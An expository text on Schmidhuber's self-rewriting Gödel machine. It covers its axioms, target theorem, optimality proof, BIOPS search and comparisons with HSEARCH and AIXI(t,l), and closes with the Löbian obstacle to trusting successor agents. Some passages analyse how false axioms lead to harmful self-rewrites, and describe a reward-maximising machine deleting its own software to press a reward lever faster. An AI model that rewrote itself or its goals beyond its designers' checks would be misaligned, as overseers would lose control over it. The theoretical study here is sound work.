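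### Six kinds of axiom

A proof about the machine's future rewards relies on axioms about the machine, its task and its surroundings. The table lists the six kinds of axiom. Some of its examples come from *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), a later journal version of the design.

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of computation changes the storage | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
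| Reward | Which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what computations and actions cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular two-bit input is 11 |
| Environment | What the designer knows about how inputs depend on earlier outputs | Some unknown but deterministic program produces the inputs |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, probability, statistics and operations on strings of bits | The usual rules for calculating an expected value |
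| Initial state | The contents of the storage at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The machine's overall goal | The formula for u |

In the machine, each axiom is a string of symbols. The hardware example, written out almost in full, is:

for all t and n: if 1 < t < T, 0 < n < 2⁶⁴ − 1, s₁:₆₄(t) = n and s₆₅(t) = 0, then s₁:₆₄(t + 1) = n + 1

The notation s₁:₆₄(t) means the first 64 bits of the state at step t, read as a number. In this hardware, those bits hold the instruction pointer, and bit 65 is 1 when the program is about to jump. With an axiom like this for every instruction, the machine can prove, step by step, what a program will do or how long it will take, without running it.

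The environment axioms may specify exactly how the environment will behave, or only that its behaviour follows some computable probability distribution. Together with the uncertainty axioms, they let the machine prove statements about likely events. Schmidhuber's example is a theorem that, whenever certain bits have certain values, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 steps with a probability above 0.998. He suggests treating unreliable hardware in the same way, by proving that statements about the machine hold with some probability.

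With weak axioms, the machine may be unable to prove that an obviously good rewrite is good. Stronger axioms allow more proofs but are also more likely to be false, and a valid proof from a false axiom can lead the machine to accept a harmful rewrite. The machine cannot detect this error by checking the proof, because the error is in the axiom.

### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them, so they cannot be a literal list of its bits. In a program of 1,000 bits, such a list would take up the whole program and leave no room for anything else.

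The solution is to store a way of producing the description instead of the description itself. Schmidhuber makes the point in one sentence: software may include a program that can print the software. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. The following instruction works in the same way:

Write these words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write these words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

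Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted words will write out the entire line. The line can be finite because it uses the quoted words twice, once to be copied without quotation marks and once to be copied with them.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) connects this trick with the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. His answer was a machine that carries a description of itself on a tape. The machine follows the tape to build a new machine, then copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine. The tape does not need to describe itself, because the machine copies it without interpreting it.

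A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene generalizes the idea. It states that for any computable operation on a program's text, there is a program that performs the operation on its own text. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the theorem as a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions.

A Gödel machine can reconstruct any part of its initial software for use in a proof. Its description of that software need not be complete, since many theorems about the machine's behaviour hold regardless of the starting values of some bits. Even with a complete description, the proof searcher would have to work out what the instructions do.

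### Six instructions for building a proof

Proof techniques can change *proof*, *switchprog* and *switchbit* only through six special instructions.

The proof is a numbered list of theorems, and two of the instructions extend it by logic. `get-axiom(n)` adds the nth axiom to the list. `apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n and adds the result. Suppose theorem 4 is "the new routine is faster" and theorem 7 is "if the new routine is faster, the machine finishes more tasks". Applying modus ponens to them adds "the machine finishes more tasks". If a proof technique calls for a rule that does not fit the given theorems, the searcher interrupts the technique.

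delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free storage, after which apply-rule can no longer use it. This lets the machine work through proofs that are too long to keep in storage all at once.

Another instruction, state2theorem(m, n), reads bits m to n of the storage and adds a theorem stating what values they had at a certain step. For example, a proof technique that calls state2theorem(6, 9) at step 7,770,000 might obtain the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The 5,555 steps in between allow for the instruction's own checks and for reading the clock. These observations bring in information from the environment, because inputs are part of the storage. They can also save effort, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it outputs.

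The machine can also get outdated values when it reads its own storage. The instruction pointer, for instance, changes many times while a program reads it, so the value would be out of date before the theorem was complete. The state2theorem instruction therefore first checks whether the bits might change during the reading, and adds no theorem if they might. In some cases the machine can still deduce the value by analysing the code.

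The remaining two instructions connect the proof to a rewrite. One, set-switchprog(m, n), copies a string of bits from the scratch area into *switchprog*, making it the current candidate. The other, check(), tests whether the latest theorem justifies running that candidate and, if so, runs it.

No other instruction can add a line to the proof. Every line is therefore an axiom, an observation or a consequence of earlier lines, so the machine does not need to verify the finished proof separately.

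### The target theorem

check() looks for a theorem of one particular form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ here means "with this bit set to this value". Both sides describe the machine and its environment at the same future step, t₁, and differ only in *switchbit*. It is 1 on the left, so the machine will run *switchprog*, and 0 on the right, so the machine will continue with its present software. The theorem means that switching to *switchprog* at t₁ brings more utility than not switching.

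If the machine is deterministic, its present state determines which of the two cases will happen. The formula still makes sense because it compares two hypothetical states, and a proof technique usually has to analyze them without first computing which one will occur.

If the machine keeps its present software, it also continues the proof search, so the right-hand side covers any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem depends on this.

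The theorem refers to a specific time step because the value of a rewrite depends on the machine's remaining lifetime, and because the machine needs time to match a finished proof to its actual state. The left-hand side must include the time taken to switch and to run *switchprog*.

A proof of the target theorem only has to establish which utility is larger, without calculating either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

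Schmidhuber also describes a more permissive version that uses ≥ in place of >. The machine would accept any rewrite it had proved would not make things worse, including rewrites that made no difference.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* classes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", which accepts a change only if it comes with a proof. The paper also proves that no gate that always returns a yes or no can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose a candidate contains a copy of the gate, uses it to work out the gate's verdict on the candidate itself, and then performs badly if the verdict is yes and well if it is no. Either verdict is wrong. A Gödel machine with sound axioms avoids the wrong verdict because it will never find a proof in favour of such a candidate. But it may search forever without ruling the candidate out, and it misses some real improvements in the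 same way.

### One rewrite from start to finish

A successful rewrite goes through these stages. The step numbers are only illustrative.

1. **Proposal.** A proof technique writes a new program in the scratch area. set-switchprog copies it into *switchprog*.
2. **Proof.** The technique builds a proof about a step in the near future, say t₁ = 500,000. One way is to prove first that *switchprog* will still hold the new program at that step and that p will still be the original software. The technique then proves that, if both conditions hold, switching is better than not switching. Modus ponens combines the two results into the target theorem.
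3. **Time check.** The technique calls check(), which recognises the target theorem on the last line. Suppose it is now step 499,000. If setting the switch takes 200 steps, there is enough time. If it were already step 499,900, check() would stop without doing anything, and the technique would need a proof for some later step.
4. **Switch.** check() changes *switchbit* from 0 to 1. It then reads the clock repeatedly until step 500,000 has passed, so that the bit has the value that the theorem assumed.
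5. **Handover.** check() transfers control to *switchprog*, which carries out the rewrite.

Once *switchbit* is 1, nothing can stop the handover, and the machine has no built-in way to undo a change. The program *switchprog* will include protection against a mistake in the axioms only if the machine can prove that such protection is worth having.

If *switchprog* makes a small change, it can then reset *switchbit* to 0 and return control to the proof searcher, which continues from where it stopped. A large change may replace the proof searcher with a different one.

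### An example with two rewrites

The right-hand side of the target theorem can be larger even when a rewrite would be an obvious improvement. For example, a machine might run for 1,000,000 steps and earn a reward of 1 for each task it finishes. If its initial software takes 100 steps per task, it finishes 10,000 tasks without any changes.

At the start of the machine's life, the proof searcher finds rewrite A. Making the rewrite takes 50,000 steps, during which the machine does no other work, and cuts the time per task to 80 steps. The machine would then have 950,000 steps left and finish 950,000 / 80 = 11,875 tasks. Without the rewrite it would finish 10,000, so rewrite A seems well worth making.

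But suppose that the searcher will find rewrite B at step 100,000. B also takes 50,000 steps to make, and it cuts the time per task to 40 steps. If the machine waits for B, it finishes 1,000 tasks in the first 100,000 steps, uses 50,000 steps to make the rewrite, and finishes 21,250 tasks in its remaining 850,000 steps. If it makes A and later B, it still finishes 21,250 tasks after making B, but only 625 before, because making A takes half of the first 100,000 steps.

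| Course of action | Tasks before step 100,000 | Tasks after step 100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Rewrite A only | 625 | 11,250 | 11,875 |
| Rewrite A, then B | 625 | 21,250 | 21,875 |
| Wait for B | 1,000 | 21,250 | 22,250 |

The machine should wait. When A is the candidate in *switchprog*, the left-hand side of the target theorem is 21,875 if A leaves the proof searcher in place, or 11,875 if A removes it. Both values are below the right-hand side, 22,250, so the theorem is false and a machine with sound axioms cannot prove it. The machine could prove that A is better than never changing at all, but check() would not accept that theorem, because a proof in favour of A has to cover what the searcher would find later.

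This result holds because the machine needs 250,000 steps to recover the time it spends on A. In that time the unchanged machine finishes 2,500 tasks. The rewritten machine finishes the same number, since it spends 50,000 steps on the rewrite and completes 2,500 tasks in the remaining 200,000. B would replace A long before then. If B were not due until after step 250,000, the machine would do better to make A in the meantime. Even without B, A would be a bad choice once the machine had fewer than 250,000 steps left to run, which is why each target theorem applies to a particular step.

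The example assumes that proof search takes no time, whereas in a real Gödel machine it takes time that could go to tasks. It also assumes that the searcher finds B at step 100,000 whether or not the machine has made A. In practice, A might change the searcher too. If A sped up the search enough to find B before step 70,000, making both rewrites would be better than waiting.

The machine also seems to have advance information that the searcher will find B. If that information were uncertain, the machine would compare expected utilities. Suppose the searcher will either find B at step 100,000 or never find it, and that if it doesn't, the machine makes A at that step and finishes 11,625 tasks in total. Compared with making A immediately, waiting then gains 375 tasks if the searcher finds B and loses 250 if it doesn't, so waiting is better if the chance of finding B is above 40%. To justify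 making A immediately, the machine would have to prove that the chance is below 40%, which means proving something about the future results of its own proof search.

### What a Gödel machine might change

Schmidhuber lists eight kinds of self-change that a Gödel machine might prove useful. The simplest changes only how the machine divides its time between the problem solver and the proof search. For example, a machine near the end of its life may gain little from further rewrites, so it could give most of its remaining steps to the problem solver.

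The machine might also rewrite only its problem solver. The new solver could run experiments to learn more about the environment and use the results to collect more reward later. An experiment can be worth running even if it shows that the old behaviour was right, because the machine has to judge the experiment by its expected result.

The value of a limited rewrite is usually easier to prove than that of a complete one. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. The agent has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can probably prove that it should set out now and leave the details and tomorrow's plans until later. This example uses the permissive version of the target theorem. Under the strict version, the agent would have to prove that leaving now was better than any alternative its proof search might find in the next few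 minutes.

The machine can also rewrite its proof searcher, which is a case of recursive self-improvement. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases it would keep searching for proofs but speed up some of the searcher's subroutines, or try proof techniques in an order that suits its task.

The machine can also change its axioms. For example, it might add theorems it has already derived, so that later proofs can start from them. This would save time without adding assumptions. Schmidhuber specifies that the machine must first prove, under the old axioms, that the change is useful. Similarly, the machine can replace its utility function only if doing so is better according to the old one.

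The machine could also improve its hardware, although no program can write directly to the parts of storage that the hardware controls. Schmidhuber's example is a machine with a known life of 100 years that spends 10 of them building a faster computer out of materials in its environment. If it received no reward during those 10 years, it would need at least a ninth more reward per year over the remaining 90 to make up the loss. It would also need axioms about its environment detailed enough to prove that the construction would work.

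The last kind of change removes the machine's ability to improve itself by proof. In some environments, the best strategy is to repeat one simple action as quickly as possible, such as pressing a lever that delivers a reward with each press. Once the machine is pressing the lever as fast as its software allows, the proof searcher only takes up time that could go to pressing. If the searcher takes half of the machine's steps, deleting it could double the number of presses. The machine may delete the searcher along with most of its other software, provided it first proves that nothing the searcher could still find would be worth more than the extra presses.

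## What the Gödel machine's optimality theorem proves

Schmidhuber's main result about the Gödel machine, Theorem 4.1, is that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for the machine's own proof searcher to find another. This is a narrower claim than that the rewrite is the best anyone could make.

### The theorem and its proof

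Theorem 4.1 applies to any utility function a designer can write down formally, and it assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. Suppose the machine runs the program *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, which states that switching now yields more utility than carrying on. Then, by Theorem 4.1, starting *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

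Schmidhuber's proof is one paragraph long and has three steps:

1. The machine has two options. It can run the present *switchprog*, or it can leave *switchbit* at 0 and carry on.
2. A machine that carries on keeps its proof searcher running. The utility of carrying on therefore already includes every later rewrite that this searcher would find, and all the rewards that would follow.
3. If some later rewrite made waiting the better option, the target theorem would be false, and a machine with consistent axioms could not have proved it. Since the machine did prove it, switching is better.

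The optimality result comes almost entirely from the form of the target theorem. Theorem 4.1 adds only that what the machine has proved is true. The machine does not automatically take the first improvement it finds, because each rewrite has to be better than waiting and continuing to search.

The relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, gives a correspondingly weaker result, that switching is at least as good as waiting.

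Readers asked Schmidhuber what stops later rewrites from being destructive, since the first one may replace the proof searcher. They also asked whether the machine needs another level to improve its improver, and another above that. He answered that a proof of the target theorem, which states that switching to the new software is better, covers both cases. The utility of switching includes everything the new software will do for the rest of the machine's life, including its effect on all later rewrites. In this sense, all the "meta-levels" collapse into one.

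This follows from the formula, but it makes the proofs harder. To approve a new proof searcher, the machine has to prove something about rewrites the new searcher has not yet found. If the new searcher uses the same axioms, the machine also runs into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far a proof-based system can rely on a successor like itself.

### What "optimal" is relative to

A rewrite is optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. If the rewards are a poor measure of what the designer wanted, the machine's rewrites will be optimal for that poor measure.

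Optimality also depends, less obviously, on the searcher. A poor searcher makes "optimal" a lower standard, because waiting for it to find a better rewrite is worth less. In the earlier example, a machine could make rewrite A, which cut the time per task from 100 steps to 80, or wait for rewrite B, which cut it to 40. Suppose the searcher would never find B, and the machine can prove that waiting brings no more than the 10,000 tasks it would finish unchanged. A brings 11,875, so A is globally optimal. A programmer who knew about B could have installed it at the start, and the machine would have finished 950,000 / 40 = 23,750 tasks, twice as many.

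The theorem also covers only the rewrites that a machine makes. A machine that never proves a target theorem runs its initial software for its entire lifetime and trivially satisfies the optimality theorem. The optimality theorem does not guarantee that a useful rewrite will occur or limit how long one will take.

### Is consistency enough?

The third step of the proof depends on consistency, but a consistent system can prove false statements. Suppose one of the axioms is that each press of a red lever brings a reward of 3, when the actual reward is -3. This axiom is false but consistent with the others. From it, the machine could validly prove that it should replace all its software with a program that presses the lever, even though this rewrite would be worse than waiting.

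Consistency would be enough to rule out proofs of false target theorems if the machine could also disprove every such theorem, because proving one would then create a contradiction. This is possible in principle if the machine has a known, finite life, receives no inputs, and has true and complete axioms about its hardware and initial state. A long enough proof can then follow both courses of action step by step, calculate which has the higher utility, and so disprove the target theorem if it is false.

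No such proof is available for a machine that interacts with a partly unknown environment. The argument then holds only if every target theorem the machine proves is true. This condition is weaker than full soundness, since a false theorem about something irrelevant does no harm unless the machine uses it in a later proof. But it is much stronger than consistency, and the designer has to ensure it by choosing true axioms.

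The consistency assumption has to hold throughout the machine's life. The machine adds what it observes to its proofs, so after pressing the lever it could add the theorem that the reward was −3, which would contradict an axiom that the lever pays 3. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove a target theorem for any candidate. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an event with a probability below 1 may fail to happen. But an axiom that gives the lever a 99% chance of paying 3 is nearly as misleading as one that makes the payment certain.

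### Predicting one's own search

To prove that a rewrite is better than waiting, the machine must first set an upper limit on the value of waiting. In the example with A and B, that limit depended on the chance that the searcher would find B.

The machine cannot always take the most direct approach, which is to prove that its searcher will never find anything better. Gödel's second theorem rules this out in an important case, when the machine has unlimited time and storage and its searcher tries all proof techniques. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove every statement, and the searcher would eventually find a proof justifying another rewrite. A proof that it will never find one would therefore also prove that the axioms are consistent, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do.

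A finite lifetime removes that barrier in principle. The machine then only has to prove that the searcher will find nothing better in, say, the next million steps, which it could do by working through them. Without a shortcut, though, this proof takes about as long as the search itself, and the opportunity may pass in the meantime.

The machine can sometimes take a shortcut in proving that a rewrite is better than searching further. If the environment can never give more than one unit of reward per step, and a rewrite will earn one unit on every remaining step, then no later rewrite can do better. The proof can also be easier if the rewrite leaves the search intact. Schmidhuber's example doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, so the new searcher may find everything the old one would have found, only sooner. The machine can then compare the two searches without knowing what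 either will find.

In Schmidhuber's view, the difficulty depends on the task and the axioms. It is easy to construct tasks with short, trivial proofs, and others for which no proof exists. In between, he writes, we usually don't know in advance whether a provable improvement exists. When readers objected that automated theorem-proving is very hard, he replied that important proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, already relied heavily on computers, and that people and Gödel machines face the same fundamental limits. The practical problem remains, because a Gödel machine can't improve itself until it has proved a hard theorem, which a mathematician could simply put aside.

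### How BIOPS looks for proofs

Theorem 4.1 holds for any initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber proposes Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which adapts a general search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

The designer gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which sets its share of the search time. These probabilities are the searcher's "bias". If the programming language has K instructions, a technique that is n instructions long might have probability 1/Kⁿ, so that short techniques get the most time. No complete technique in the language is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the probabilities at or below 1.

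BIOPS works in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 1/2^i, each for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. It clears the scratch area after each technique. A technique that needs more time starts again in the next phase with twice as many steps.

For example, suppose the language has 8 instructions, and a useful technique is 5 instructions long and needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps to produce its proof. Its probability is 8⁻⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. BIOPS first runs it in phase 15, for one step. It gets 32 steps in phase 20 and 512 in phase 24, and it finishes in phase 25, when it gets 1,024.

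Because the probabilities add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps of running time. Phases 1 through 25 therefore take at most 2²⁶ − 2 steps in total, or about 67 million, and about half of these are in phase 25. Clearing the scratch area adds some overhead, which Schmidhuber puts at not much more than the time spent running the techniques. Not counting that overhead, the search takes up to about 65,000 times as long as the technique would take alone.

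This ratio depends on the technique's probability, not on the theorem's difficulty. If the same technique needed 2²⁰ steps to prove a harder theorem, BIOPS would finish in phase 35, after at most about 69 billion steps, again about 65,000 times as long. Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1 states the general result that if some technique proves theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, BIOPS needs O(f(k)) steps. This holds because the factor 1/P(w) does not change with k.

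This factor grows quickly with the length of the technique, which the O() notation does not show. A technique with 20 instructions has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. If it also needs 1,024 steps, it finishes in phase 70, by which time the search may have taken 2.4 × 10²¹ steps. At a billion steps per second, that is about 75,000 years. Theorem 5.1 holds for both techniques, but only the shorter one would be useful to a machine with a life of 100 years.

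If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the machine can use what it has already found. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) describes OOPS, a version of Levin's method that stores successful programs and spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest one. He estimates that OOPS is at most about 8 times slower than an ideal searcher with the same bias.

In the 2004 experiments, OOPS solved 60 tasks in a row on a personal computer. It first learned to write k 1s followed by k 2s, for every k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days. Within a few more days it found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to 30 disks, whose shortest solution has more than a billion moves. Reusing code from the first group of tasks made part of this search about 1,000 times faster. This shows that such a search can benefit from experience, but none of the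 tasks involved proving anything about OOPS itself.

### Universal search, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l)

Three earlier methods also have optimality theorems, and each keeps its central search procedure fixed. Levin's universal search handles problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it as running all programs in parallel, giving each n-bit program a fraction 1/2^n of the time, and checking every output. If an n-bit program solves the problem, universal search takes at most 2^n times as long as that program and the check together. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10³⁰.

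Universal search cannot maximize reward over a lifetime because, as Schmidhuber notes, testing even one way of behaving could take the whole lifetime. A Gödel machine tries to prove how the test would turn out instead of running it.

Hutter's own method, HSEARCH, handles any problem with a precise specification, even if answers are hard to check. It divides its time among three processes:

- The first, with 10% of the time, lists proofs. It looks for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
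- The second, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the present input.
- The third, with 80%, runs the program that has the lowest limit so far.

For any program with such a proof, and with time limit t(x) on input x, HSEARCH takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d do not depend on x. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and mathematicians know others that take on the order of n^2.81. If there is an undiscovered method that takes on the order of n² log n steps, with a proof that it works, HSEARCH will come within a factor of about 5 of its proven time limit on large enough matrices, without anyone having to discover the method first.

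The constants behind "large enough" can be enormous. If the proof is m bits long, c is on the order of 40 × 2^(m+1) × m². A 1,000-bit proof, about two lines of text, makes c about 10³⁰⁹. In the 2004 paper, Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite". Hutter calls his own bounds on the constants "tremendous".

AIXI(t,l) is Hutter's method for maximizing reward in an unknown environment. It is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* explains how the computable version works. It uses programs that suggest actions and predict their own future reward. Before acting, it generates every string of a chosen length L and keeps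 those that prove that some program never overestimates its reward. On every cycle, it runs each approved program of up to l bits for t steps, then takes the action suggested by the one that predicts the highest reward.

Without the ban on overrating, a useless program could win by predicting an enormous reward. But the check requires a long set-up, which takes O(L² × 2^L) steps according to Hutter and O(L × 2^L) according to Schmidhuber. The two figures differ by a factor of L, which is small compared with 2^L. After the set-up, each action could still take about 10³³ steps with l = 100 and t = 1,000.

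| Method | Problems it handles | What it cannot modify | Main hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | Those with answers that are quick to check | The rule that divides time among programs | A factor of 2^n for an n-bit program |
| HSEARCH | Any with a precise specification | The proof search and the scheduling of its three processes | An added constant of about 2^m for an m-bit proof |
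| AIXI(t,l) | Maximizing reward in an unknown environment | The proof search and the rule for choosing among programs | About 2^L steps of set-up, then t × 2^l per action |
| Gödel machine with BIOPS | Maximizing any utility function that a designer can formalize | The hardware | A factor of about 1/P(w) until a rewrite reduces it |

According to Schmidhuber, the fixed parts of the earlier methods typically cause constant slowdowns of far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which those methods can never reduce. A Gödel machine can reduce such a slowdown because it can rewrite its own proof searcher, and it has a reason to because its utility function can count every step. It can also skip proofs that don't affect its utility, whereas HSEARCH looks for programs that work on every possible input, even when only one input matters.

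Schmidhuber suggests using HSEARCH or AIXI(t,l) as the Gödel machine's first problem solver. Suppose AIXI(t,l) is still in its long set-up, earning no reward, in an environment where each press of a lever brings one. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

The comparison favours the Gödel machine only after it has found a useful rewrite. Until then it depends on BIOPS, which also has a large constant, and if the first useful proof needs a long proof technique, the machine may never speed up its search. Schmidhuber acknowledges this at the end of his paper, where he asks which generally useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the initial searcher does not have to prove them from scratch.

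### Incompleteness, Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem

Because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof, and the machine will ignore them. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much either if no proof exists. But people adopt many improvements without proof after trying them out, and so does Schmidhuber's own success-story algorithm. Methods based on tests can adopt useful rewrites that the Gödel machine would ignore for lack of a proof, though they sometimes keep a bad change. One can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem.

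Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some of these functions have a property, such as giving the output 7 for at least one input, and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Schmidhuber accepts that, on an extreme reading, only trivial improvements might then be provable. But he points out that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

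A Gödel machine needs a proof for only one good rewrite, not a way to classify every program, and Rice's theorem does not prevent it from finding proofs in particular cases. The theorem also doesn't cover speed, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can always tell whether a modified program performs well enough. Their proof assumes that performance depends only on the function computed, so it leaves out changes that only make a program faster, including many that a Gödel machine would look for.

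Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Hutter explains that HSEARCH avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness. A Gödel machine likewise ignores speed-ups that it cannot prove useful. Some speed-ups may not matter anyway, since a program that is faster only on inputs too large to arrive in the machine's lifetime adds nothing to its utility.

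Readers also asked about the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Schmidhuber answered that these theorems apply only to problems drawn uniformly at random from a finite set. A designer who can write useful axioms about the environment already knows that its problems are not drawn this way.

### A claim about an introspection threshold

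In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued, in a paper about large language models, that another kind of self-improving program can inherit the optimality guarantee. They proposed an "introspection threshold", where introspection is the ability to simulate one's own operation, by analogy with von Neumann's idea that a machine below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than itself. They conjectured that a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with this ability, but added that the ability does not guarantee better performance.

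Their program reads its own source code and simulates itself for a limited number of steps. An evaluator judges the record of the simulation, and a modifier writes the next version of the code. To obtain the guarantee, Zhang and colleagues replace both parts and add axioms and a utility function. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the record contains a valid proof of a target theorem, and the new modifier is BIOPS. They prove that the program makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine, and conclude that Theorem 4.1 applies to it.

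With these replacements, the program differs from a Gödel machine only in its layout, so the theorem carries over. None of its parts has to be a language model. Like Schmidhuber, Zhang and colleagues assume that consistent axioms make a proven comparison of utilities true, so their argument has the same gap.

A system built around a language model could claim the guarantee only under strong assumptions. Its axioms would have to be sound, at least for target theorems. They would also have to describe its software well enough to compare switching with waiting, which could mean proving things about the behaviour of billions of weights. The system would need a formal proof for every change, and a test score or the model's own opinion would not be enough. It would also have to account for the time it spends simulating itself, because the value of a rewrite depends on how much of the machine's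 life is left when it happens, and the equivalence proof matches only the order of the rewrites and the behaviour between them.

A language model could have the smaller role of suggesting proofs for a separate program to check. Theorem 4.1 allows any initial searcher, so bad suggestions would waste time without leading to bad rewrites. But the value of waiting to rewrite would then depend on what the model might suggest later, so the system would also have to prove a limit on how useful those suggestions could be.

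Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection", or partial and unreliable self-knowledge, in present language models, and do not claim that these models have crossed their threshold. They note that an agent that rewrites the code around its model leaves the model unchanged, and that no established evidence shows deployed models can read and control their own weights. They also write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and can only approach it as the simulations get longer. This fits the original version of their program, which judges changes by simulation, but contradicts the guarantee they claim for the version that requires proofs.

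## Trusting a successor and building a prototype, 2011–2016

Before a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher with another that acts on proofs, it has to prove that the new searcher's proofs will lead to good decisions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this much harder than it looks, and in 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. At the time, Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, was trying to build a working Gödel machine. He was also helping to build a different kind of self-improving system, which judged its parts by their performance.

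### Why demand a proof?

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. The pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. They refined the work at workshops run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he explained why he did not want to rely on tests for some self-modifications. A test may miss a fatal mistake, and the AI runs that risk again with every change. For example, if each change has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the AI's goals, the goals have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 changes. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth proven change is as safe as the first.

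Yudkowsky applied this argument only to changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to the code that represents the system's goals. He also expected early self-modification to happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough to make proofs about it realistic.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and let φ be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is:

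If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem limits when arithmetic can prove the statement in quotation marks, even though the statement seems harmless and one would expect it to be provable. For example, arithmetic cannot prove that *if* it proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true, unless it can also prove the conjecture itself, which nobody has yet proved or disproved.

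The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ.
2. Add the axiom "φ is false" to T and call the new system S. S is consistent, because a contradiction in S would give a proof of φ in T.
3. S contains everything in T, so it proves the conditional. It also has the axiom that φ is false, so it proves that T does not prove φ.
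4. S can carry out the reasoning in step 2 for itself. It can therefore go from "T does not prove φ" to "S is consistent". But a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

If φ is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. In this case Löb's theorem is Gödel's second theorem. Löb's version is more useful here because it applies to each statement separately, including statements about what is safe or useful.

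### From the theorem to the obstacle

Suppose a program controls the valve on a water tank. It opens the valve only after proving in T that opening it would not flood the room. The program now considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same T. To approve the replacement, it tries to prove that the new version will never flood the room:

1. From the new version's code, the program proves that the new version opens the valve only after finding a proof in T that opening it is safe.
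2. So whenever the new version opens the valve, T proves that opening it is safe.
3. To conclude that opening the valve really is safe, the program needs the statement "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T already proves that opening the valve is safe.

The new version checks whether opening the valve is safe because sometimes it isn't. In those situations, a consistent T with true axioms cannot prove the statement in step 3, so the program cannot approve the new version by this argument. A person who believed that T proves only true statements would approve it immediately, but T cannot prove that about itself.

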